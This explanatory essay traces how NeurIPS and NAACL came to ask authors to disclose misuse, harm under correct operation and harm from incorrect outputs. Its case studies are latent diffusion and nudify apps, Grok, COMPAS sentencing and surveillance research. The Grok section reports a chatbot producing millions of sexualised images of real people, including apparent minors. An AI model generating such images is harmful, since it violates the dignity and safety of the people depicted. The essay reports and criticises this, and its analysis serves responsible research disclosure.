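# Three kinds of harm AI researchers are asked to disclose: misuse, correct operation and incorrect outputs

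## What authors are asked to disclose and where the three categories came from

Several artificial intelligence (AI) conferences ask researchers to consider three categories of harm their work could do. When people use a system as its makers intended, harm can arise under correct operation, where the outputs are right, or from incorrect outputs. The third category, misuse, is use outside what the makers intended, whether malicious or careless. A language technology conference gave these categories to its reviewers for papers submitted in late 2020. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, added them to its own instructions in 2021, and they remain there in 2026.

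### Conferences, peer review and disclosure

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, and its researchers publish much of their work at yearly conferences. Authors submit papers by a deadline, other researchers review them, and the conference presents the accepted papers and publishes them in its proceedings. NeurIPS is among the largest of these conferences. It had more than 20,000 registered attendees in 2020, up from roughly 13,000 the year before, according to Larochelle (2020), its general chair that year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports over 9,400 full paper submissions in 2020. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) lists 1,898 papers in the proceedings, so about one in five submissions was accepted.

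Peer review decides which papers a conference accepts. Reviewers read a paper without knowing who wrote it, area chairs weigh the reviews, and program chairs run the process. The 2026 NeurIPS guidelines list four criteria for reviewers, which are quality (whether the work is sound), clarity (whether the paper explains it well), significance (whether other people will build on it) and originality (whether it offers something new). None of these criteria covers the harm the result might do. Conferences have added that question alongside the criteria, in several forms.

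A broader impact statement is a passage in a paper on the good and bad effects the work may have on society. NeurIPS first required one in 2020. The phrase was already familiar from grant applications, since the US National Science Foundation judges proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts". Funders mostly want to hear about benefits, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) observes, but NeurIPS also asked for the bad effects.

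A paper checklist is a list of questions on research practice and societal impact that authors answer and submit with their paper. Only a small part of it concerns harm. Most of the sixteen items in the 2026 NeurIPS template cover topics such as proofs, error bars, computing resources and licences.

In an ethics review, reviewers chosen for the task read papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged for ethical concerns. Unlike the statement and the checklist, the review leaves the judgement to somebody other than the author. Under the 2021 NeurIPS rules that Beygelzimer and colleagues set out, the ethics reviewers write comments, the authors may respond, and the ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

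Universities already had institutional review boards (IRBs) for research ethics, but an IRB's job is to protect the people on whom researchers experiment. It pays much less attention to what happens once others apply the results, as Prunkl and colleagues note. The linguist Emily M. Bender makes the same point about language research in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*, the slides of a 2024 talk, noting that the people affected often fall outside the definition of a "human subject". For example, a person whom a finished system wrongly identifies as a criminal took part in no experiment. However, an IRB steps in before the research starts, while a conference sees only completed work, so a conference's disclosure rule comes too late to change how the authors did the research they submit.

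### From two phrases to three questions

NeurIPS required authors to state the potential broader impact of their work, including ethical aspects and future societal consequences, and to discuss positive and negative outcomes. The requirement was public by 24 February 2020, when Ofer quoted it on the forum LessWrong in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to*. No kinds of harm are listed in the passage Ofer quoted, but the organisers came closer to naming some when they gave their reasons. Prunkl and colleagues quote them as saying that researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the beneficial applications of their research.

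That phrase covers two of the later three categories, one of them only in part. Nefarious uses are malicious misuse, which leaves out the well-meaning user who applies a tool where it does not belong. The consequences of failure are harm from incorrect outputs. The phrase omits harm under correct operation, and the sentence mentions technology that works and is used by the people it was made for only as a source of benefits.

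The organisers' practical advice was looser than this one phrase, so it would be unfair to read too much into the wording. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) offered model sentences to complete: one on positive impact, one on "negative consequences" of any sort, and one urging caution about the "failure of the system". An author could fit harm under correct operation into the second, but the advice singled out failure and offered no separate sentence for harm from a system that works. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), a paper on why developers struggle to foresee harm, describes the new requirement in the organisers' exact words.

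The missing category came from natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly body, runs several conferences, including EMNLP and NAACL, the meeting of its North American chapter. In March 2020 the ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing. EMNLP 2020 was the first of these conferences whose call for papers referred to the code. NAACL 2021's organizers had more time to prepare and used it to write guidance.

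The NAACL 2021 questions are named for the year of the conference, but the ethics FAQ they accompanied came out in late October 2020, about seven months before the conference met in June. NAACL's report on the process dates the FAQ's release to one month before the submission deadline (NAACL, 2021), and its calendar gives that deadline as 23 November 2020 (NAACL, 2021). By 7 December, Bender (2020) had linked to the FAQ in *Societal impacts of NLP*, a talk for students. Reviewers must have worked through the list of ethics review questions by 20 January 2021, when authors began to respond to their reviews. ACL's *Ethics Review Questions*, a page for a sister conference that reused most of the text, thanks the two NAACL ethics chairs, Emily M. Bender and Karën Fort, for drafting it.

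The harm questions applied to papers on "tasks beyond language-internal matters", which is to say papers whose results somebody might put to use outside the study of language. For those papers the list, which Bender reprints in the 2024 slides, has seven questions. The first two ask whether the paper describes how people would deploy the technology in actual use cases, and whether the computer's task matches that deployment. Then come the three on harm:

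- harm when the technology is "being used as intended and functioning correctly";
- harm when it is "being used as intended but giving incorrect results";
- harm "following from potential misuse of the technology".

A sixth question asks for checks on any learning a system does from its users after release. The last asks whether any of the harms would fall disproportionately on marginalised or otherwise vulnerable people.

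Neither the chairs' report nor Bender's slides give a source for the threefold split. In a December 2020 talk, Bender instead sorts risks by who suffers them: people who chose to use a system, people who had no choice, and people who never touched it. One example in the talk is a job applicant who scores poorly in a screening interview because the virtual agent conducting it copes badly with the applicant's variety of the language. Bender also urges researchers to ask what the "failure modes" are, which is close to the NeurIPS wording of that year. Two observations in the later slides show why "failure" would not be enough as a heading. Systems trained on prestigious varieties of a language work less well for stigmatised ones, which harms their speakers. But better coverage of the stigmatised varieties enables more surveillance of those speakers, which can harm them too. An author given only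 "nefarious uses" and "failure" as headings would report the first problem, propose better coverage as the solution, and miss the second.

In 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs replaced the compulsory section with the checklist. They had reviewed a survey of the 2020 authors and concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. Authors could now discuss societal impact anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. NeurIPS (2021) also published guidelines for its ethics review that year, acknowledging that none had been publicly available before.

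Beygelzimer and colleagues, who were those program chairs, say they took inspiration and "in some cases, exact wording" from a range of documents, including the NAACL ethics review questions. The three harms are the clearest borrowing, since the NeurIPS sentence repeats the NAACL phrases almost word for word. NAACL's question about systems that learn from users also has a looser counterpart in the remedies that NeurIPS suggests, one of which is to monitor how a system "learns from feedback over time".

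NeurIPS added "(intentional or unintentional)" before "misuse", which covers the careless users whom the earlier word "nefarious" had left out. It also merged three questions into one sentence of advice. A NAACL reviewer had to check separately whether the paper addressed each harm. A NeurIPS author answers a single question about societal impact, and the three harms appear further down, in the guidelines, so an author who discusses only misuse can truthfully answer "yes". I think this second change matters more than any other in this history, and it is easy to miss because the wording hardly changed.

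The wording then spread within language research and also returned to it through NeurIPS. Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021), in *Just What do You Think You’re Doing, Dave?*, report that ACL-IJCNLP 2021 and EMNLP 2021 both adapted the NAACL guidelines, and that the first round of ethics review at NAACL revealed many disagreements. Two years later, the *Ethics Review Questions* for EACL, the ACL's European conference, included the three harm questions nearly unchanged. The program chairs of NAACL 2022 had introduced their own checklist, which NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* describes as largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. The current *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, used by ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's shared reviewing system, applies the three categories to benefits as well as harms.

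### The question on the 2026 checklist

Broader impacts are item 10 of the sixteen in the template that authors fill in. NeurIPS asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts" of the work. Authors answer Yes, No or N/A and justify the answer in one or two sentences. One of the guidelines below the question lists three kinds of harm: those that could arise when the technology is "being used as intended and functioning correctly", those that could arise when it "gives incorrect results" in its intended use, and those that follow from misuse.

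On 13 April 2026, the item's wording on the conference website's guidelines page was different from the template's. NeurIPS asked there only about "potential negative societal impacts", and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", and made the written justification optional. For a paper that discusses harms but no benefits, the answer is "yes" to the website's question and arguably "no" to the template's.

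The template explains the three short answer options twice, once for the whole checklist and once for this item, so their meaning is less settled than it seems.

| Answer | Meaning for the checklist as a whole | Meaning for the item on broader impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The justification points to the relevant section | The paper discusses positive and negative impacts |
| No | Acceptable with a proper justification | The paper does not address societal impact, and the author explains why |
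| N/A | The question is not applicable, or the information is not available | The work has no societal impact, and the author explains why |

The last row is awkward because "Not applicable" can mean two things. It can mean that the question does not suit the paper, or that the work has no societal impact, which is a bold claim for almost any research that people may go on to use. The website gives only the first meaning. The template gives the first in its general instructions, which authors are told to delete before they submit, and the second in the guidelines under each item, which they are told to keep. The published paper therefore shows only the second meaning, directly below the author's answer.

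*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026), which prints the 2026 checklist, compares ten methods for predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death, across 49 datasets. The researchers answer N/A on broader impacts, on the ground that the work has no "obvious or inherent / direct links to potential harms". That is reasonable for a comparison of statistical methods, but it addresses only harm, while the definition of N/A printed beneath it concerns impact of every kind. The paper also calls accurate predictions of this sort highly relevant in many real-world applications, which is hard to reconcile with having no impact. By the template's definitions, they probably should have answered "no" with the same justification. One paper can't show how often this happens, but the form makes this mistake easy.

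The confusion between declining to discuss a paper's societal consequences and saying that none are foreseeable is older than the checklist. In its 2020 FAQ, NeurIPS told authors whose work was very theoretical or general that they could call the discussion "not applicable". A few lines later, it also let them answer by stating that the work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

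According to the template, answering "no" to a checklist question is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and in general neither "no" nor N/A is grounds for rejection. If a paper omits the checklist, however, the conference desk-rejects it, meaning the chairs reject it without review. Reviewers do treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, and "yes" is "generally preferable". The item on whether the abstract matches the results warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" or an N/A, but the item on broader impacts has no such warning. The 2021 program chairs went further and promised guidance under which reviewers would reward authors, not punish them, for being frank about negative impacts.

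The conference publishes the final checklist with the paper, so readers can see a "no" answer. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook also includes a Code of Ethics, under which authors should communicate the "known or anticipated consequences" of their research, in the checklist or elsewhere. Penalties for violating the code can go as far as revoking a paper's publication status. An author who expects serious harm and answers "no" without explanation might therefore be penalized under the code, though not under the checklist's own terms.

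The guidelines under item 10 also list examples by topic: malicious or unintended uses, fairness, privacy and security. In 2021 the chairs' examples also included the environmental impact of training huge models. The 2026 list omits it, although the Code of Ethics still covers the environment. The guidelines also limit how far authors must look. Authors should point out a harmful application if there is a direct path to it, meaning that the link from the paper's contribution is short and specific enough for the conference to expect them to state it. The guidelines give the example of deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. Authors need not point out such applications for a general-purpose method, such as a training algorithm, that has many uses and is not tied to any one of them.

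### Sorting a harm by two questions

The three categories come from asking whether the use is intended and whether the output is correct. These two yes-or-no questions give four possible cases. A use is intended if it matches the purpose and setting the makers say the technology is for. An output is correct if it is the right answer to the task the makers set, such as the right name for a face or an accurate translation.

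| | The output is correct | The output is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **The use is intended** | Harm under correct operation | Harm from incorrect outputs |
| **The use is not intended** | Misuse | Misuse |

Misuse fills two of the four cells. Once a use falls outside the intention, the checklist stops asking whether the output was right.

Suppose a paper presents a more accurate face recognition model, and its authors say the model is intended to identify people in public camera footage for police. They might describe one harm from each category in a sentence, as follows.

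- Correct operation: the model correctly names the people at a peaceful protest, and some of them stay away from the next one.
- Incorrect outputs: the model matches a passer-by to somebody else's photograph, and police arrest the passer-by.
- Misuse: a stalker runs the released model on a snapshot of a stranger to find out who she is.

When a stalker uses a model to identify a woman from a snapshot, a correct name endangers her, and a wrong one endangers another woman who has never met the stalker. The two harms need different remedies, since a more accurate model protects the second woman but exposes the first. The checklist classes both harms as misuse. It does separate intentional from unintentional misuse, but that distinction depends on the user's state of mind, not on whether the output is correct.

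Which category a harm falls into also depends heavily on the use the makers declare. If the face recognition paper had said its model was for finding missing children, naming the protesters would count as misuse, even with the same model, cameras and protesters. NAACL partly addressed this in the first question on its list, which had reviewers look for a description of actual use cases before they considered harms. Item 10 of the NeurIPS checklist has no such step. The closest equivalent is NeurIPS's advice, in its handbook, that authors who release data or models state the intended use in the licence.

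The checklist's examples also don't always fit the three categories. The list by topic gives surveillance as an example of "malicious or unintended uses", but surveillance is the intended use in the imagined paper. Its authors could read that example, correctly conclude that nobody is misusing anything, and not mention the protesters.

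## Misuse, from deepfakes to careless deployment

The NeurIPS guidelines cover both intentional and unintentional misuse. Misuse is intentional when the user knows that the makers did not mean the technology for this purpose. The user usually wants to hurt or deceive somebody, like a man who uses an image model to make a fake nude of a colleague. Misuse is unintentional when the user means well but does not know, or forgets, what the makers built the technology for. For example, a judge might rely on a score designed for parole decisions when choosing a prison term, a situation American courts have dealt with.

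### The steps from a paper to a victim

Misuse of research usually involves several people. Researchers publish a method, and they or others release code, often with the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. A developer packages the code and weights into a tool that needs no expertise, such as an app. Someone then uses the app and harms a person who has probably never heard of the paper. Fewer people may be involved if a company keeps the weights and runs the tool itself, or if a skilled user works directly from released weights.

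Each safeguard acts at one point on this path, and its main weakness follows from where it acts.

| Where it acts | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training, before any release | Filtering harmful material out of the training data | Legitimate users lose the same abilities |
| Release of code or weights | Gated release, which gives access only to people who pass a check or accept conditions | One leaked copy defeats it |
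| Packaging and use | A licence that rules out certain uses | Somebody has to find the violator and enforce it |
| Use on the company's own servers | Monitoring, which means watching requests and outputs and blocking some of them | It stops working once people run the model on their own computers |
| After the harm | Removing the material when a victim reports it | Other people have already seen it |

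The NeurIPS 2026 Code of Ethics recommends that authors release models with a high risk of misuse in a way that allows "controlled use", for instance by having people accept a code of conduct before they get access.

Most of these safeguards do little against unintentional misuse. Gates and monitoring are designed to catch suspicious people and requests, and a well-meaning user raises no suspicion. Unintentional misuse happens because information gets lost between the researchers and the user. The researchers state a limitation in the paper, the developer shortens it to a line in the manual, and the user never reads the manual.

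### From latent diffusion to "nudify" apps

The best-documented case of a paper leading to intentional misuse begins with a method for making images with less computing. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Earlier models did this on every pixel, which took a lot of computing. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues ran the steps on a compressed ("latent") version of the picture, then expanded the result. In one of their comparisons, this was at least 2.7 times as fast as working on pixels and produced better pictures.

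In the paper's short passage on societal impact, the researchers called generative models "a double-edged sword". They wrote that lower costs would give more people access to the technology but would also make it easier to create and spread manipulated data, misinformation and spam. They named deepfakes as a common problem that disproportionately harms women. They also warned that such models can reveal their training data and reproduce its biases.

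This forecast holds up well, mainly because Rombach and colleagues tied the harm to their own contribution. They made image generation cheaper, which a misuser would also want. But in that passage they did not mention sexual images or children, and they proposed no safeguard for a release.

Within a year, in August 2022, the company Stability AI released a text-to-image model built on latent diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited two of the paper's authors, Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach, with leading the work. At first only researchers could apply for the weights. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had the code by the middle of the month, and that it lacked the filters that stopped OpenAI's rival system, DALL-E 2, from depicting public figures.

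On 22 August Stability AI released the code and weights to everybody, in a form that ran on most recent consumer hardware, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that day. The developer and blogger Willison (2022) wrote that, unlike with DALL-E, "they released the whole thing". The licence forbids users to break the law with the model, generate false information or discriminate against people. After about two weeks of restricted access, the remaining safeguards were the licence and an output filter that people running the code on their own machines could remove.

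Stability AI later removed most nude images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, and many users complained, as Vincent (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder and users are mad*. But thousands of people already had the earlier weights, which the company could not recall.

"Nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, are older than latent diffusion. *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman With a Single Click* (Cole, 2019) described one called DeepNude, which its creator had built on an image-editing method from a university paper and withdrew within days of the publicity. The idea therefore did not come from Rombach and colleagues, but the scale grew after their work. In *A Revealing Picture*, the research company Graphika (2023) counted 24 million visitors in a single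 month to 34 providers of such images, and judged that open-source diffusion models were the main reason for the growth. Graphika did not measure the models' effect, but its judgement fits the order of events and what Rombach and colleagues had predicted about the effect of low cost.

A nudify app is clearly a misuse of Rombach and colleagues' technology, but making convincing fakes is what the app's developer designed it to do. The same picture is therefore a case of misuse for the first technology and of correct operation for the second. A conference asks authors only about their own technology.

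### Grok and the response of regulators

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. It probably does not derive from latent diffusion, since the image model that xAI announced in 2024 works on a different principle. A more important difference is that one company controlled the model, the tool and the place where the pictures appeared, so it could have monitored every stage.

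On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that could alter photographs of real people to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses. X restricted it to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people after that.

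xAI's own terms ruled out pornographic depictions of real people, so in the checklist's sense these users were misusing Grok. That label puts the responsibility on the users, which is too generous to the company. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that two or three people made up Grok's safety team for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed its guardrails or never built them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, X must also assess the risks of its own service every year. None of its three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

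The regulators that opened investigations include the European Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British bodies, the Information Commissioner's Office and the online safety regulator Ofcom, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' memo *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Ofcom (2026) opened its case on 12 January, three days after X's first restriction, and by 14 October had not reached even a provisional finding. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), after X fixed a fault in its age checks, the regulator set aside the part of its case about X's duties towards children to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

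The British law also has a gap. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the law does not cover that form of generation. Ofcom can act on what happens on the social network, but not on what a chatbot makes for one person in private.

The EU changed its law. Legislators had pushed for a ban on nudification since the Grok scandal, as The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* recounts, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. The text of the amendment, from the Council of the EU (2026), treats providers differently depending on what they intend:

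- A provider may not market a system intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- A provider may not market any other system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material either, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards against this.

Under the second rule, a company cannot defend itself by saying its users broke the terms if it could have foreseen that they would. The amendment's examples of safeguards are cleaning data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are meant to match the state of the art and to work against foreseeable attempts to get round them.

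Under the same text, the ban should not stop anyone from developing the technical ability to generate images, so a paper like the one on latent diffusion remains lawful. Users break the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material, so it does not cover accidental generation. The conferences ask about more than the EU forbids, since their questions cover unintentional misuse and apply as early as the paper itself.

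Nine of the ten biggest nudify sites were still online the day the EU's ban took effect, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The one that had gone offline was subject to Estonian law. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is a real threat to xAI but much less of one to an anonymous website outside Europe. That may be why the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading.

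### What the counts of misuse measure

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) is an early attempt to count misuse across all its forms, based on about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved imitating real people or faking evidence, and most needed hardly any technical skill. Sophisticated attacks on the AI systems themselves were rare. Journalists favor incidents that are new or involve somebody famous, so the collection is better evidence of the kinds of misuse than of how common each one is.

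The images in the Grok episode were public, which allowed a different sort of count. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 1.8 million of them, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images from an 11-day period. Its researchers classified the sample with the help of AI and found that 12,995 images were sexualised, which scales up to about three million across the full set.

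The centre's estimate for children, 23,000 images, is less precise because it is based on only about a hundred pictures in the sample. Chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction, and mistakes in judging ages could add further error. An estimate a fifth lower would still be about 18,000 images, an appalling number for 11 days.

A third study, by the nonprofit AI Forensics, began before the feature's launch and covered the week to 1 January. Of the images it examined, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. Although the three studies used different definitions, all three found that making sexualised images was a main use of the tool that week. The number of such images is not a count of victims, because some may show consenting adults or nobody real, and one woman may appear in hundreds.

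Counts of people are much smaller than counts of pictures, but they also need careful reading. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudify tool. Many of the other results were traces in a search index, and the images may have been removed or may never have existed. Eight is therefore the firm figure for members with deepfakes online at the time, though a search by name misses unlabelled images.

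### Is a campaign that makes a video misusing the generator?

Politics was already prominent among the incidents that Marchal and colleagues collected, and by the US midterm elections of November 2026 campaigns were spending heavily to promote AI-generated ads. Poynter, a journalism institute, put the total at $187 million, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). That was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because campaigns had spent only about $60,000 in 2024. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

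Campaigns used the generators both to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a factory or a crowd, and to make a deepfake of a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, October 2026) describes both uses. It reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose this.

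Advertising is an obvious use for a video generator, so a campaign that generates footage of a factory for an ad is not misusing the generator unless its maker has ruled out political work. Some makers have done so. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, excluded political campaigning altogether. If two campaigns make the same ad with different companies' generators, one may be misusing its generator while the other is not, and voters could not tell which from watching the ads.

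The fabricated monologue is a clearer case, because the makers of video generators commonly forbid deceptive imitation of real people. It is misuse if the maker forbids this and harm under correct operation if not, though the candidate is harmed either way. Leaving out the disclosure is harder to classify. Marchal and colleagues had already described uses that break no rule and are not openly malicious, but that blur the line between the authentic and the fake. An undisclosed stand-in for stock footage fits that description, and calling it misuse would extend the term to most advertising.

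### A risk score at sentencing

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Northpointe meant it to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole. In Wisconsin, the scores also went into the reports that judges read before sentencing.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and his risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. But the assessment report included a warning that its scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

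Loomis appealed, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. It also ordered that every report containing the scores carry a longer warning, including the fact that Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had given other reasons for it.

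It is hard to know from that case whether the score changed anything, but another Wisconsin case gives clearer evidence. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes the sentencing of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor and the defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing Tim Brennan, who had created COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months, and said that without COMPAS the original sentence would probably also have been 18 months, six months shorter than the one he imposed.

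None of these judges meant any harm, and in Loomis's case the warning was in the same document as the score. The court's remedy was a better warning, although a warning had just failed. A number that looks relevant is hard to ignore, even with a warning beside it. Unintentional misuse tends to happen when someone uses a tool for a related decision about the same people, whose data are already available, so authors can look for it there. Researchers who predict reoffending, for example, could easily foresee that judges would use their predictions in sentencing.

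### What one safeguard cost

Filtering the training data is the only safeguard in the table that still has an effect after the weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

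The 9.5-point loss affects defenders as well as criminals, because people who defend computer systems test them by attacking them. The benefit is also modest, since the filter undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Filtering should work better where the harm depends on particular content, as it does with nude images, and the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggest that users noticed the loss.

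### Does naming a misuse advertise it?

One reason for authors not to write about misuse at all is that someone might get a harmful idea from a broader impact statement. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls this an attention hazard, in which pointing to a dangerous idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public.

Warnings about dangerous weapons have, in at least one case, drawn a hostile group's attention to them. *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (Cullison, 2004) published a memo in which an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simply people could make them.

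Still, the worry that warnings help people misuse research is weak for most machine learning papers. When Rombach and colleagues mentioned deepfakes, DeepNude was more than two years old, and their few sentences on misuse were of no practical help to anybody. Any practical help came from the method and, later, the weights. Leaving the warning out of a dangerous paper protects nobody if the paper still includes the method.

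Authors can also name a harm without explaining how to cause it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022), which NeurIPS lists as further reading in its code, warns that the team's AI drug-design software could also propose toxic molecules, but does not list the new ones. For security flaws, NeurIPS tells authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, which gives the owner a chance to repair the flaw.

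That arrangement depends on having something to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps defenders most when they can find a fix and spread it quickly, and that this is often harder for AI misuse than for software bugs. For example, no patch protects a woman's photographs from a nudify app. The objection is therefore strongest when a misuse is new, easy and hard to defend against, and in that case an author would do better to consult the ethics reviewers before publishing the details. When a misuse is as familiar as deepfakes, silence mainly keeps the information from people who might have added a safeguard before the release.

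## Harm from systems that work as intended

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from using a system in ways its makers did not intend. When police use face recognition to find a wanted man in a crowd and it identifies him correctly, nobody has broken a rule or misused the system, so these safeguards would not prevent any harm that results.

A system can harm people who neither built it nor use it, even when its outputs are correct and its user acts on them and gets the desired result. For example, a face recognition system that helps find a suspect may also scan the faces of passers-by, and a system that translates a manual cheaply may put a translator out of work. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

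Commercial pressure does little to reduce harm from systems that work as intended. Errors waste users' time and money, so users complain and the makers have a reason to fix them. A passer-by harmed by a system that works correctly is not a customer and may not know whose software it was. Many machine learning papers offer better accuracy, which reduces errors but can make this harm worse, because an accurate system is worth using in more places and on more people.

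People also disagree about when a correct match counts as harm, though hardly anyone defends a false match. A correct match can lead to the arrest of a rapist, which nearly everybody wants, or to a list of the people at a peaceful protest, which some officials want but the protesters oppose.

### How much computer vision research is about people

Surveillance is the main example, and much of its technology comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) examines how computer vision research feeds into surveillance. The study uses more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the field's most influential conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

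The researchers randomly selected 100 of the more recent papers for close reading, along with one patent citing each. A team of six read the documents line by line, including the figures, and recorded what kind of data on people each technology extracts. If a document fitted several kinds, they recorded the one closest to the human body. They also looked for features that would hinder surveillance, to avoid missing evidence against their own view.

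| What the technology takes data from | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and roads | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified, such as "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things that are not human | 1% | 1% |

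The first four rows add up to the study's headline figures, 90% of papers and 86% of patents. Those totals include methods that identify nobody, such as labeling the furniture in an office. The first two rows alone add up to 71% of papers and 65% of patents, which is better evidence that the field mostly studies people. Not all of that work is surveillance in the everyday sense, since the first row would include a headset that tracks its own wearer's eyes.

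Kalluri and colleagues could not read 40,000 documents by hand, so they searched all the patents for words that indicate the targeting of people or of the places where people live and work. They call a patent with at least one such word a surveillance patent. Among CVPR papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% for papers from the 1990s to 79% for papers from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

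Most of that fivefold rise comes from growth in patenting, because the number of papers with any citing patent grew about three and a half times over the same period. The increase from 50% to 79%, however, suggests a change of direction, and the papers' titles support this. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, and "action" and "person" of the 2010s. A word search still can't fully justify the label "surveillance patent", because a patent on a car that brakes for people could qualify, and many patents never become products.

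The pattern extends beyond face recognition and a few institutions. In 69% of the subfields with enough patented papers to judge, most of those papers led to surveillance patents. The same was true of 74% of institutions and 83% of countries. In a commentary accompanying the study in *Nature*, Jathan Sadowski saw "an intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by the military, the police and companies, according to a press release from Nature Asia.

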